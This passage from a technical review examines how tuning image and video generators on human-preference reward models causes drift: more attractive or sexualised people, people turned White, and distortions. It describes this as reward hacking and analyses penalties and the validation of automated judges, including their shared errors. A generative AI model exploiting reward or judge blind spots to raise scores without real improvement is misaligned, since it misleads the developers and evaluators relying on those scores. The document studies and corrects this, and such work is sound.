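A developer might object that none of this is a fault, since tuning on human preferences is meant to produce images that people like. If most people like attractive faces and cheerful scenes, a generator that produces more of them has improved as intended. Guo and colleagues consider a version of this objection: that a default that pleases the majority is a practical design choice.

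The objection is partly right. If a developer deliberately makes faces more attractive when the prompt says only "a portrait", that change is not drift. But a developer who tunes on HPS v2.1 to get better images may not have intended to make people more attractive.

This preference is clearer when the prompt asks for an unattractive or angry face. PixArt-α could draw an unattractive face on request, but stopped doing so once it was optimised for HPS v2.1. Guo and colleagues found a similar problem in DanceFlux, a version of FLUX tuned on HPS v2.1 and CLIP scores. In about 64% of cases, its image for a prompt requesting unbeautiful features matched that prompt no better than its image for the original caption did. Its average BLIP score for angry faces was 0.27, compared with 0.51 for FLUX.1 Dev, but for happy faces it scored 0.61, compared with 0.50.

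Tuning does not always have this effect. A version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium tuned on PickScore was not significantly worse than the original at following the unbeautiful prompts. Google's Nano Banana followed them well and could also make conventionally attractive images, so a generator with a pleasing default can still follow other requests.

In the rater study, people told to judge fidelity still tended to favour attractive faces. That preference may justify generating such faces, but not reporting the resulting rise in score as an improvement in fidelity. A developer who wants more attractive faces can say so and measure fidelity separately.

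Average taste also differs from the tastes of individual users. *Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste* (Maerten, Verwiebe and colleagues, 2026) collected about 70,000 ratings of 5,077 images, from roughly 15 people per image. HPSv3's rank correlation was 0.51 with the average ratings but 0.40 with individual users' ratings. Part of this gap arises because averaging reduces random error in the ratings. But when two users disagree about which of two images is better, any model that gives each image a single score must be wrong about one of the users. A model that also used information about the user predicted 61% of such choices correctly for users it had trained on and 55% for new users.

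Maerten and colleagues then tested whether optimising for these scores produced images that people liked. A language model repeatedly rewrote a prompt, and a scoring model selected the version whose image scored highest. Participants made 7,650 comparisons between the resulting images, which covered 18 prompts and personalised images for six users.

| Images | Preference score, Elo scale |
|---|---|
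| Optimised for the participant's own taste | 1065 |
| Optimised for another participant's taste | 1038 |
| Not optimised | 1016 |
| Optimised for HPSv3 | 959 |
| Optimised for Q-Align, a general quality score | 922 |

The difference between HPSv3 and no optimisation means that people would choose the unoptimised image about 58% of the time. Raising a score trained on popular taste made the images less popular, so we can't defend the objection by simply assuming that a higher score means more satisfied users. Images optimised for another participant still beat the unoptimised ones, so people's tastes overlapped enough for a common default to be useful. Optimising for the participant's own taste added a further 27 points.

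## What happens when a generator is tuned toward those preferences?

Suppose a reward model scores an image by its quality plus 0.6 times an unrelated feature, such as glossy lighting. A judge scores it by quality plus 0.5 times the same feature. A developer tunes a generator on the reward, which raises the feature by 1 and lowers quality by 0.2. The reward rises by 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 and the judge's score rises by 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, so the judge seems to confirm an improvement. If the judge gave the feature no weight, its score would fall by 0.2, matching the drop in quality.

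If Q is quality, F is the feature and b is the judge's weight on the feature, then

change in the judge's score = ΔQ + b·ΔF.

With these numbers, a judge's score rises whenever b is above 0.2, even if b is less than half the reward model's weight on the feature. Averaging several judges is the same as using one judge with their average weight, so it helps only if some of them give the feature zero or negative weight. A judge with a strongly negative weight overstates the decline in quality. At b = −0.3, its score falls by 0.5.

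The reward model's own weight on a feature determines which trade-offs raise the reward. Glossier light is easier to produce than correct hands. Adding one unit of the feature raises the reward whenever it lowers quality by less than 0.6 units, and here it lowers quality by 0.2.

Comparing the two scores gives little warning because they differ by only 0.1, which is the change in the feature multiplied by the difference between the two weights. This gap shrinks as the judge's preference gets closer to the reward model's. The judge's score would have risen by the same amount if quality had really risen by 0.3 and the feature had stayed the same.

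### Four rewards and eight metrics

Hong and colleagues tracked how different scores changed as they tuned a real generator, Janus-Pro, which builds an image from a sequence of visual tokens. They used reinforcement learning with four reward settings:

- HPS alone
- Grounding DINO, an object detector that looks for the objects in the prompt
- ORM, a VLM trained to judge whether an image matches its prompt
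- HPS combined with Grounding DINO

Eight metrics were tracked during training, which lasted about 3,000 steps. HPS, PickScore, the LAION aesthetic predictor and DeQA, a predictor of image quality, measure visual appeal. Grounding DINO, ORM and VQAScore measure the match with the prompt. UnifiedReward measures both.

Tuning on a reward mostly raised that reward's score and similar ones. Tuning on HPS raised HPS and the aesthetic score, while the Grounding DINO and ORM scores fell. Tuning on Grounding DINO or ORM raised the score used as the reward but lowered HPS, the aesthetic score and DeQA. Combining HPS and Grounding DINO produced smaller and steadier gains. The first experiments used the 1-billion-parameter version of Janus-Pro, and the 7-billion-parameter version showed similar trends.

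A developer who tuned on HPS would therefore have seen progress when evaluating with the aesthetic predictor but a decline with Grounding DINO. PickScore is closely related to HPS, but its scores did not rise consistently under any of the four rewards. PickScore may put less weight on whatever HPS tuning strengthened, or a loss of quality may have cancelled the gain. The training curves cannot distinguish between these explanations.

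The images also changed in ways that fit the rewards. Tuning on HPS, with or without Grounding DINO, produced vivid backgrounds and over-saturated colours. Tuning on Grounding DINO or ORM alone produced simpler scenes centred on the requested objects. Under every reward, Hong and colleagues found distorted objects, such as misshapen tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head.

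They describe this as reward hacking, raising the reward without improving what it was supposed to measure. The evidence on distortion is weaker than the evidence on the metrics, because it consists of examples and an automated artefact score. That score did not rise meaningfully under any of the four rewards, which suggests tuning failed to remove distortions. It does not show that tuning caused them, because the untuned generator may have drawn misshapen rackets too.

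### Rewards that overlook distortion

Hong and colleagues then tested the reward models directly on 202 pairs of images. Both images in a pair had the same prompt, but only one had a visible distortion, so a good reward model would score the clean image higher. In the table's accuracy figures, a tie counts as half right.

| Scoring model | Clean image scored higher | Tie | Distorted image scored higher | Accuracy |
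|---|---|---|---|---|
| MANIQA, an image-quality predictor | 80 | 0 | 122 | 0.39 |
| LAION aesthetic predictor | 84 | 0 | 118 | 0.42 |
| DeQA | 104 | 0 | 98 | 0.51 |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 0.53 |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 0.56 |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 | 0.58 |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 0.65 |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 0.68 |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 0.80 |

Random guessing on 202 pairs would give an accuracy between 0.43 and 0.57 about 95% of the time. HPS and DeQA are within that range, so there is no sign that they detect these distortions. For the prompt "a photo of a handbag left of a toaster", for example, HPS gave the clean image 0.227 and the distorted one 0.290. MANIQA and the aesthetic predictor are below the range, which suggests a slight tendency to score the distorted images higher. Grounding DINO and ORM usually gave both images the same score.

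HPS gives distortion almost no weight, so its result reflects insensitivity to distortion rather than a preference. Hong and colleagues selected the pairs, so the figures apply to this kind of fault and are not general error rates.

ArtifactReward is their own remedy. It asks Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a VLM, whether an image contains unrealistic artefacts, and computes

ArtifactReward = p(no) / (p(no) + p(yes)).

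The question began as a single line. An automatic procedure repeatedly collected images that the VLM had misjudged, rewrote the question in response and kept the versions that best separated clean images from distorted ones. This procedure needed only about 200 labelled images. Hong and colleagues include a final version in their supplement. It mentions irregular lighting, object placement and blending errors, and instructs the VLM to ignore deliberate artistic styles. If the images used to refine the question overlapped with the 202 test pairs, the accuracy of 0.80 is too high.

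### Higher realism scores for unrealistic images

Hong and colleagues describe the images from HPS tuning as unrealistic. But after HPS tuning, the smaller Janus-Pro scored higher in every column, including realism, on WISE, a benchmark they used to evaluate the finished generators. All scores in the table run from 0 to 1.

| Generator | Consistency | Realism | Aesthetic quality | WiScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
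| Janus-Pro-1B, untuned | 0.242 | 0.355 | 0.379 | 0.278 |
| Tuned on HPS | 0.296 | 0.452 | 0.612 | 0.359 |
| Tuned on HPS and ArtifactReward | 0.300 | 0.576 | 0.547 | 0.380 |
| Janus-Pro-7B, untuned | 0.434 | 0.547 | 0.553 | 0.469 |
| Tuned on HPS | 0.416 | 0.475 | 0.653 | 0.451 |
| Tuned on HPS and ArtifactReward | 0.426 | 0.661 | 0.582 | 0.488 |

Niu, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *WISE*, built the benchmark to test whether generators can use knowledge that a prompt only implies. Its 1,000 prompts include "Einstein's favorite musical instrument", which calls for a violin. The judge is a May 2024 version of GPT-4o. It sees the image, the prompt and an explanation of what the prompt requires, and gives all three scores in one reply, each from 0 to 2. The combined score is

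WiScore = (0.7 × consistency + 0.2 × realism + 0.1 × aesthetic quality) / 2.

The higher realism score is consistent with the description of the images, because the tuned images could be more realistic than those of a weak untuned generator and still look unrealistic. The score of 0.452 in the table corresponds to an average of 0.9 out of 2, and under the instructions, a 1 is for images with noticeable unrealistic elements.

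The gain could also come from the judge, since GPT-4o may share some of HPS's bias toward bright, polished pictures. Hwang and colleagues found that brightening an image often raised GPT-4o's score for how well the image matched its prompt. GPT-4o also gives its three scores together, so the large gain in aesthetic quality may have influenced the realism score.

The results for the larger Janus-Pro count against the simplest version of this explanation. After HPS tuning, GPT-4o scored it 0.100 higher on aesthetics but 0.073 lower on realism. With 1,000 prompts, the realism changes for both sizes are too large to be sampling error, but the larger model's 0.018 fall in consistency could be. GPT-4o can therefore rate an image highly for beauty without also rating it highly for realism. It could still partly prefer what HPS rewards, since in the additive model the same judge can report a gain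 for a weak generator whose quality improved and a loss for a stronger one whose quality fell.

Results from other judges were mixed for the smaller model. After HPS tuning, its faithfulness score from EvalAlign, a VLM trained on human annotations, fell slightly from 0.764 to 0.757, while its perception score from LMM4LMM, a benchmark with two specially trained judges, rose from 0.406 to 0.424. Both scores fell for the larger model. The most direct way to find out whether the smaller model's realism improved would be to have people rate its images from before and after tuning.

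Niu and colleagues did check WISE in other ways. Two newer VLM judges ranked 13 generators in almost the same order as GPT-4o, and WiScore agreed with people more closely than other automated metrics did. But the generators' scores ranged from 0.23 to 0.62, a much wider spread than one round of tuning produced. Consistency also makes up 70% of WiScore, so WiScore's agreement with people is weak evidence that the realism score agrees with them too.

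WISE scores from different papers are not always comparable either. Niu and colleagues report a WiScore of 0.35 for the untuned Janus-Pro-7B, while Hong and colleagues report 0.47. Different image-generation settings or versions of GPT-4o could explain this gap, which is about seven times the change from HPS tuning. *Scaling Properties of Text Conditioning in Visual Generation* (2026) calls scoring with the May 2024 GPT-4o the "legacy" protocol.

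Adding ArtifactReward to HPS increased realism for both sizes of Janus-Pro but removed some of the gain in aesthetic quality. EvalAlign's score also rose, from 0.757 to 0.930 for the smaller model and from 0.854 to 1.068 for the larger one. GPT-4o and EvalAlign were not used in training, so these results are better evidence of improvement than a rise in ArtifactReward's own score. However, all three are VLMs that assess similar qualities, so they may miss the same faults.

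### Sexualised images and changes of race

Abdel Magid and colleagues studied how reward models change the people in images. They ran 100 steps of ReNO, the noise-adjusting method that made faces more attractive in Mannering and colleagues' work, on three fast generators (SDXL-Turbo, SD-Turbo and a version of PixArt-α). This shows which way a reward model pushes an image, but tuning the generator's weights could distribute the effect differently across prompts.

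The test for sexualisation used prompts for a full-body photo of a man or woman, often doing something ordinary such as eating a pizza. A classifier for sexual or otherwise unsuitable content sorted the images into four levels, and any image above "neutral" counted as sexualised. Optimising for PickScore raised the share of these images by an average of 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. The largest increase for any pairing of generator and reward model was 25 points, when PixArt-α was optimised for PickScore.

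The classifier might be more likely to flag a woman than a man in the same clothes, so Abdel Magid and colleagues also measured bare skin, excluding the face, as a share of the visible person. With PickScore, this share rose 2.3 times as much for women as for men. This measurement does not use the classifier, so the classifier's bias is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

To study race, the researchers used prompts that named one of 15 occupations but no demographic group, such as "photo of a doctor working in a hospital". They started with images of people from different groups and optimised each image to raise a reward model's score, then repeated the process to lower it. As a neutral baseline, they optimised a measure of fine detail that involves no training data.

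The table shows how many people labelled Asian, Black or Latino before optimisation were labelled White afterwards, averaged with equal weight for each group. The last column combines Abdel Magid and colleagues' published percentages with their group sizes.

| Score optimised | Non-White to White, score raised | Non-White to White, score lowered | White share of all images after raising the score (62% before) |
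|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | 89% | 25% | 95% |
| ImageReward | 76% | 30% | 90% |
| CLIP | 36% | 14% | 67% |
| PickScore | 21% | 24% | 54% |
| LAION aesthetic predictor | 20% | 27% | 44% |
| Neutral baseline | 20% | 11% | 61% |

Tuning toward either HPS or ImageReward changed most non-White people in the images to White. If a developer used one of these models as the reward and the other as the judge, both scores could rise as non-White people disappeared from the images. By contrast, tuning toward PickScore or the aesthetic predictor lowered the overall White share, because many people who started as White were labelled Black or Asian afterwards.

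Gender also changed. With ImageReward, 39% of women became men and 10% of men became women. With HPS, the shares were 16% and 13%. Mannering and colleagues found that tuning on HPS v2.1 made faces more often female, but their prompts were about faces rather than occupations. The direction of a gender shift may therefore depend on the prompt as well as the reward model.

### How well the race result holds up

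The starting images may be one weakness of the race experiment. The generators rarely drew some groups unless the prompt named them, so Abdel Magid and colleagues had to search for noise that would produce those groups. For each combination of race, gender and occupation, FLUX.1 Dev made three reference images from an explicit prompt. The search then adjusted the noise for 400 steps to make the generator's image more similar to the references, as measured by CLIP. The prompt included the person's gender for the first 200 steps and named only the occupation for the last 200.

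The search often failed to match its targets. Only a quarter of the target combinations were White, but 62% of the 1,800 starting images were, and only 78 were Latino. Even the successful starting points could be fragile, because if a generator nearly always draws a White doctor, a small change to the noise might bring the White doctor back, whichever images the reward model scores higher.

When the optimisation changed only fine detail, 20% of non-White people became White, and this neutral baseline gives an estimate of the effect. (The paper's main text describes the baseline as increasing detail and its appendix as reducing it, but the study ran both directions.) The baseline might disturb the images less than HPS does, so reversing the optimisation is a fairer comparison. Lowering the HPS score, with the same reward model, starting images and step settings, turned 25% of non-White people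 White, compared with 89% when the score was raised. Fragile starting points can therefore explain only a minor part of the results for HPS and ImageReward. CLIP's 36% is closer to the baseline, and PickScore's 21% is almost the same.

The race labels are a separate weakness because they come from CLIP, the model from which HPS and PickScore also started. The labeller compares each image's CLIP embedding with the average embedding for each group, taken from portraits of real people who reported their own race and gender, and picks the closest group. If CLIP mistook smooth skin or studio light for a sign that someone was White, raising HPS could add White labels, and lowering it could remove them, without changing anyone's apparent race. The reversed optimisation can't rule this out, because the labels would follow the same pattern if apparent race did change. The baseline shows only that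 the labels do not change with every disturbance.

The similarity between CLIP, the labeller, and some of the reward models doesn't explain the results. ImageReward builds on BLIP instead of CLIP, yet its effect was nearly as large as that of HPS, while PickScore builds on CLIP and had almost no effect beyond the baseline. CLIP itself had a much smaller effect than HPS. The published examples also show visible changes in the people. The exact percentages are less certain without a comparison between CLIP's labels and human labels.

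A third explanation fits both controls. The generators may draw White people with fewer faults because they draw them most often. *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference* argues that a reward model that scored only fidelity would then still push images toward White people. The drift would be the same, but a developer would have to correct the generator rather than the reward model.

### Scores for matched images

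Abdel Magid and colleagues also tested the scores without optimising anything. They used three collections of matched images, in which the people differ in race or gender while the rest of the picture stays nearly the same. This test needs neither searched starting points nor CLIP's race labels. For each reward model, collection and prompt, they rescaled the scores to a standard deviation of 1 and fitted

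score = β₀ + β₁·race + β₂·gender + β₃·(race × gender) + error.

They also ranked the racial groups by score within each matched set. HPS and ImageReward scored White people highest and Asian people lowest, which fits the optimisation results. This order held even when the prompt described a "dishonest" person, so the preference does not depend on a flattering description. VQAScore, by contrast, ranked White people above Black people for positive descriptions and below them for negative ones.

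PickScore and CLIP showed smaller preferences in the same general direction as HPS. But optimising for PickScore lowered the overall White share, so a reward model's scores on finished images do not always predict how tuning a generator against it will change the output. Cai and colleagues found a similar mismatch for gender when they tuned video generators.

Gender differences were largest for occupations. The reward models tended to give higher scores to whichever gender holds most of the jobs in an occupation in the United States. The exceptions were all in occupations held mostly by women, many of which still had higher scores for men. The differences were smaller in a collection of pictures that showed uniforms and workplaces, perhaps because these gave the models other evidence of the occupation.

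Matched images still differ in small ways, such as earrings, facial hair and background details. One group's pictures could also contain more faults than another's. The matched-image test therefore supports the direction of the HPS and ImageReward results but does not fully separate a preference for a group from a preference for better-drawn images.

### Penalties, mixed rewards and GARDO

The usual way to limit these changes is to penalize the generator for moving away from the reference model. In the formula for the optimal tuned generator, β, the strength of the penalty, divides the whole reward. A stronger penalty therefore reduces both drift and improvement, because it weakens the push toward the unwanted feature and toward quality in the same proportion.

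Mixing several rewards can change the proportion itself. An equal mix of two rewards that weight the feature at 0.6 and 0.4 still gives it a weight of 0.5, while an equal mix of 0.6 and −0.6 gives it a weight of 0. So a second reward helps most when its preferences oppose those of the first. Hong and colleagues mixed HPS with Grounding DINO, which made training steadier, but the images were still over-saturated.

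He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, apply the penalty only where they have reason to distrust the reward. They compare how an image ranks within its batch on the reward used for training and on two other scores, ImageReward and the LAION aesthetic predictor:

distrust = (share of the batch it beats on the training reward) − (average share it beats on the other two).

An image that beats 95% of the batch on the training reward but only 30% and 40% on the other two scores, an average of 35%, gets a value of 0.95 − 0.35 = 0.60. At the start of training, the penalty applies to the 10% of images with the highest values. This should catch images that exploit the training reward alone, but not those with a feature that raises all three scores.

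GARDO also replaces the reference model with the current generator at least every 100 training steps, so that an outdated reference does not hold back progress. The penalty then limits how fast the generator moves but no longer how far it can move from the original, so many small changes can add up. To preserve variety, GARDO gives more weight to high-reward images that differ from the others for the same prompt, as measured by embeddings from the DINOv3 encoder.

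He and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on GenEval's score for 2,000 steps.

| Generator | GenEval | Aesthetic score | ImageReward | PickScore | HPSv3 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 0.63 | 5.07 | 0.83 | 22.40 | 9.70 | 21.84 |
| No penalty | 0.95 | 4.80 | 0.73 | 21.92 | 6.73 | 15.60 |
| Ordinary penalty | 0.81 | 5.15 | 0.97 | 22.50 | 10.17 | 21.73 |
| GARDO without the diversity step | 0.95 | 5.01 | 0.90 | 22.10 | 8.61 | 19.98 |
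| GARDO | 0.95 | 5.09 | 0.95 | 22.34 | 9.27 | 24.95 |

(The run with the ordinary penalty also skipped a step in which GRPO divides reward differences by their standard deviation. When all the images for a prompt score almost the same, that division magnifies meaningless differences. Skipping it without a penalty raised HPSv3 only from 6.73 to 6.91, so it explains little of the penalty's benefit.)

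GARDO reached the same GenEval score as training without a penalty and avoided most of the losses on other scores. Although He and colleagues describe all the other scores as unseen, two of them, the aesthetic score and ImageReward, helped decide which images to penalise. The diversity measure is not independent either, because it uses the same DINOv3 embeddings as the training. PickScore and HPSv3 played no part in training, and GARDO finished slightly below the untuned generator on both. The ordinary penalty gave higher values on both, but a lower GenEval score after the same number of steps.

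Two further tests rely less on preference scores. When He and colleagues tuned the generator to write text correctly, training without a penalty lowered its GenEval score from 0.63 to 0.52, while training with GARDO gave a score of 0.65. They also trained generators to draw between one and nine objects and then requested ten. The untuned generator drew ten objects 1% of the time, compared with 28% after training without a penalty and 38% with GARDO. The gain extends beyond the training prompts, although an automated count could contain errors. He and colleagues did not report a comparison by human raters.

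With a different tuning algorithm, DiffusionNFT, GARDO raised GenEval to 0.95 and improved all five of the other scores that rate individual images on quality or prompt matching, including HPSv3, which rose from 9.70 to 12.17. But the generator's measured diversity fell by a third, from 21.84 to 14.57.

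## How can one tell a real improvement from agreement between judges?

In the last of He and colleagues' experiments, five scores besides the training reward rose together. This may reflect a real improvement, or the automated judges may share a bias that raised all five scores. Their agreement is stronger evidence of improvement when their errors overlap less. An evaluator can't measure that overlap from the judges' scores alone, and also needs people to judge some of the tuned generator's output.

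### What agreement establishes

Suppose two judges answer yes-or-no questions about images, each is right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens in 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of cases. High agreement is therefore normal for accurate judges, but inaccurate judges that make the same errors also agree.

Abdulrahman, Poupart and Kothawade (2026), in *Rewriting Without a Rewriter*, used a fairly cheap VLM, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, to check whether images met each requirement of their prompts. To validate it, they compared its verdicts with those of larger models on a subset of 350 images. Qwen agreed with GPT-6 Sol on 90.2% of the requirements, and GPT-6 Sol agreed with Gemini 3.1 Pro on 93.4%.

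The two large models could agree 93.4% of the time at very different levels of accuracy. If they made errors independently and at the same rate, each would be right about 96.6% of the time. If both gave the same wrong answer on 10% of the requirements, their average accuracy would be 86.7%. The agreement rate shows only that one of the two was wrong on the 6.6% of requirements where they disagreed.

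The comparison shows that the cheap judge can largely stand in for the expensive ones. Better evidence that the generator improved comes from GenEval's original object detector, which works quite differently from a VLM. Measured with the detector, tuning raised the share of fully correct images by 9.2 points, close to the 7.7 points measured with the VLM judge. The tuning also did not use the judge's score as a reward, so it did not directly reward images that exploited the judge's errors.

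Evaluators can find some shared errors without human labels. If two judges both accept "the dog is running" and "the dog is not running" for the same clip, both have made a mistake. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) counts these shared contradictions to set a minimum on how much error the judges share. The count misses errors that both judges make consistently, such as always labeling a sleeping dog as running.

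Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *KnowVis*, compared several judges with people. Their benchmark tests whether images are factually accurate, such as in how a lens bends light. They first used Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge, then repeated the evaluation with the same model and with two other models. The last column of the table shows how closely each repeat matched the original ranking of ten generators, where 1 is a perfect match.

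| Judge | Agreement with people | Faults caught | Rank correlation (Kendall's tau) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, first run | 94.5% | 80.2% | |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, second run | 91.7% | 74.4% | 0.82 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 92.2% | 73.4% | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.3% | 69.1% | 0.82 |

No generator moved more than two places, so the broad ranking does not depend on one judge. Running the same judge twice changed the ranking as much as switching to another judge, which suggests that much of the difference is ordinary run-to-run variation. Only about a fifth of the checks involved a fault, so a judge that passed everything would have agreed with people about 79% of the time. Each of the four runs missed between 20% and 31% of the faults, and the stable ranking does not show whether they missed the same ones.

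Even when a judge agrees closely with people, that result applies only to the kind of images they rated. In *VIF-Bench* (2026), GPT-5's average scores for 168 images correlated with people's at 0.78, almost as high as the 0.80 between people. But a generator tuned after such a check can produce images on which the judge agrees with people much less.

### The effective number of judges

Adding judges reduces error only if their errors differ. Suppose each of n judges has errors with variance σ², and any two judges' errors have correlation ρ. The variance of their average error is

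σ² · (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n.

With independent errors it would be σ²/n. The panel is therefore worth as much as

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. Five judges whose errors correlate at 0.6 are worth 5/3.4, or about 1.5. Adding more judges of the same kind can never raise the figure above 1/ρ, which is about 1.7.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied this formula to nine text models from seven model families. The models decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 people counted as the correct answer. On 1,000 items, the models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine judges equivalent to 2.2 independent judges.

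The nine-model panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. Independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. People disagreed about many of the items, so some of these "errors" may be defensible readings, but the models still shared them.

*Hidden Clones* (Bugaud, 2026) provides the closest evidence for image judges. It tested 17 vision-language models on questions about images. The models' errors had a correlation of 0.67 within a model family and 0.53 between families. By a related formula, the 17 models were equivalent to 2.5 to 3.6 independent voters, depending on the benchmark. The task resembles filling in a checklist, but the models were not judging generated images.

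Adding a judge from a new model family usually helps more than giving the same model a new prompt. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 judge configurations to check product labels for online shops, and found that the judges' errors had a correlation of 0.53 within model families and 0.34 across them. The whole panel was equivalent to about 2.6 independent judges.

The correlation in the formula has to be between the judges' errors. *RoPoLL* (2026) reports average correlations of 0.49 to 0.71 between text judges, but these appear to be correlations between their scores. Two perfect judges would give perfectly correlated scores without making any errors. An evaluator needs human labels to separate errors from correct verdicts.

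The formula also covers only errors that vary from one output to the next. Averaging cannot remove a preference that all the judges share.

### Evidence from text models

Two studies of text models suggest that choosing a judge from another company is not enough to avoid shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, versus 33% by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. Mistakes in the answer key could explain part of this, because accurate models would then agree on a correct answer that the key marks as wrong.

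Shared errors also distort evaluations. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade the others, models less accurate than the judge scored too high, because wrong answers that matched the judge's own counted as correct. They recommend checking each pairing of judge and model against correct answers.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how similar two models' mistakes are with

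κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement),

where the expected agreement is what independent models of the same accuracy would reach. Nine models then graded other models' written answers without an answer key. All nine gave higher grades to models that resembled them. After controlling for accuracy, the correlation between grade and similarity was still 0.35 to 0.65.

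For example, Qwen2.5-72B judged a smaller Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B to be right 67% of the time. In a multiple-choice version of the test, the smaller Qwen model scored 41% and Llama-3.1-70B scored 51%.

Neither study tested image judges. For a tuned image generator, the similarity that matters most is between the judge and the reward model.

### What makes a held-out judge independent

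A held-out judge plays no part in training or selecting the generator, but it can still share the reward model's errors. Ideally, its encoder, preference data and raters also differ from the reward model's. A model with a different name may still use the same ones, and even different raters may share a preference for attractive faces.

Using a judge for selection can make its scores unreliable, even if no gradient passes through it. Suppose a developer saves 20 checkpoints of equal quality and scores each with a random error of 0.5 points. If the errors are independent, the highest score will be about 0.9 points too high on average. Selection also tends to favor checkpoints that suit the judge's systematic preferences. Rewriting test prompts until the judge's score improves has the same effect. The developer can avoid this by choosing a checkpoint with one judge and one set of prompts, then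 testing it with a different judge and different prompts.

Commercial developers often disclose too little about their models for an evaluator to confirm that two judges are independent, but the evaluator can test this directly with a small set of human labels. Among the outputs that people rejected, the evaluator compares the reward scores of those the judge accepted with the scores of those it also rejected. If the accepted outputs have much higher scores, the judge and the reward model probably share errors.

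### Correcting the judge with human labels

Human labels can also correct the judge's score. The judge scores all N outputs, and people label a random n of them. The corrected pass rate is

(judge's pass rate on all N) − (judge's pass rate on the n − people's pass rate on the n).

Statisticians call this approach prediction-powered inference. It combines many cheap predictions with a few trusted labels, which remove the average error of the predictions.

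Suppose a judge passes 70% of a video generator's clips before tuning and 80% after. On the samples that people also labelled, the judge's pass rate is 4 points higher than theirs before tuning and 15 points higher after.

| | Judge's pass rate | Judge's excess over people | Corrected pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 70% | 4 points | 66% |
| After tuning | 80% | 15 points | 65% |
| Change | +10 points | | −1 point |

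The apparent gain of 10 points becomes a loss of 1. If the developer had reused the old correction of 4 points, the corrected rates would have been 66% and 76%, and the false gain would have remained. The developer therefore has to measure the correction afresh on the tuned generator's output. (The same applies to automatic labels in a bias audit.)

The corrected figures also have a margin of error. If d is the judge's verdict minus the human verdict for one output, with pass counted as 1 and fail as 0, the standard error is approximately

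√(variance of the judge's verdicts / N + variance of d / n).

Suppose the judge scores 5,000 clips per version and people label 400 of them. The judge wrongly passes 7% of clips before tuning and 18% after, and wrongly fails 3% both times. The 95% interval for the change then runs from a loss of 6.5 points to a gain of 4.5. That rules out the 10-point gain but does not show whether the generator became slightly better or worse.

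With only the 400 human labels per version, the margin would be 6.6 points instead of 5.5. Adding the judge's 10,000 verdicts therefore narrows the margin about as much as adding 170 human labels per version would. A judge that made fewer errors would narrow it further.

The outputs that people label have to be a random sample. If people review only clips that the judge flagged, they will never see the faults it missed. The correction also treats people's verdicts as the truth, so it cannot remove errors that the raters share.

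### Detecting a change in the judge

A hosted VLM judge can change without notice, so a score may rise or fall even though the generator is the same. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) proposes checking for this by having people label a fixed set of items once and having the current judge re-score them repeatedly. Since the items and labels never change, a lasting change in the gap between the judge's scores and the labels means that the judge has changed.

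Li tested the method on text, using ratings of chatbot answers and of summaries. In the main set-up there were 200 fixed items, and the judge re-scored one of them after every five new outputs. Let g be the gap on one item, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and g₀ the average gap for the original judge. To test whether the judge has become more generous, a running total W starts at 1 and is updated after each fixed item by

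W ← W · (1 + λ(g − g₀)).

λ works like the stake in a bet and depends only on earlier results. If the judge has not changed, the average multiplier is 1, and the probability that W ever reaches 100 is at most 1%. For the chatbot answers, Li tracked five qualities in two directions, which makes ten such totals. The chance that any of them raises a false alarm is therefore at most 10%, however often the evaluator checks.

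Repeating an ordinary significance test after every new observation is a common alternative, but it raised false alarms in 75% of the chatbot runs where nothing had changed.

For the first real change, Li replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash, which moved average scores by no more than 0.072 on a 0-to-1 scale. The method detected the change in all 60 runs on chatbot answers and in 50 of 60 on summaries. With only 50 fixed items and one re-scoring per 20 outputs, it detected the change in 4 of 60 runs on each dataset.

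The second change was a stricter scoring prompt, which made the product itself appear to get worse. A separate alarm monitored the product's scores. Li's rule blamed the judge if the fixed-item alarm came first or followed within 300 outputs. It was right in 110 of 120 runs on chatbot answers and all 120 on summaries. (The abstract gives 240 for the summaries, but the results list 120 runs.)

Fixed items cannot reveal a judge's errors on new kinds of output, because the gap on them depends only on the old items, the old labels and the current judge. In the example above, the judge stayed the same while its excess rose from 4 points to 15, because tuning led the generator to make more clips that the judge overrates. A fixed set of clips from before tuning would still show an excess of 4 points. An evaluator needs fixed items to check whether the judge has changed, and fresh labels to check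 its accuracy on the tuned generator's output.

### Designing the human comparison

The most useful comparison comes from people who do not know which version made which clip. They watch two clips for the same prompt, in random left-right order, and may rate them equal. Asking only which clip is better overall is rarely enough, because a prettier clip can win even if it follows the prompt less well.

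Du, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *Reg-DPO*, a study of tuning for video generators, asked separately about video quality and prompt following. They summarised the answers as

score = (good + same) / (same + bad),

where "good" counts the comparisons that the first generator won and "bad" those it lost. With 30 wins, 50 ties and 20 losses, the score is 80/70, or 1.14. With 60 wins and 40 losses it is 1.5, although the ratio of wins to losses is the same. Publishing the three counts avoids this ambiguity.

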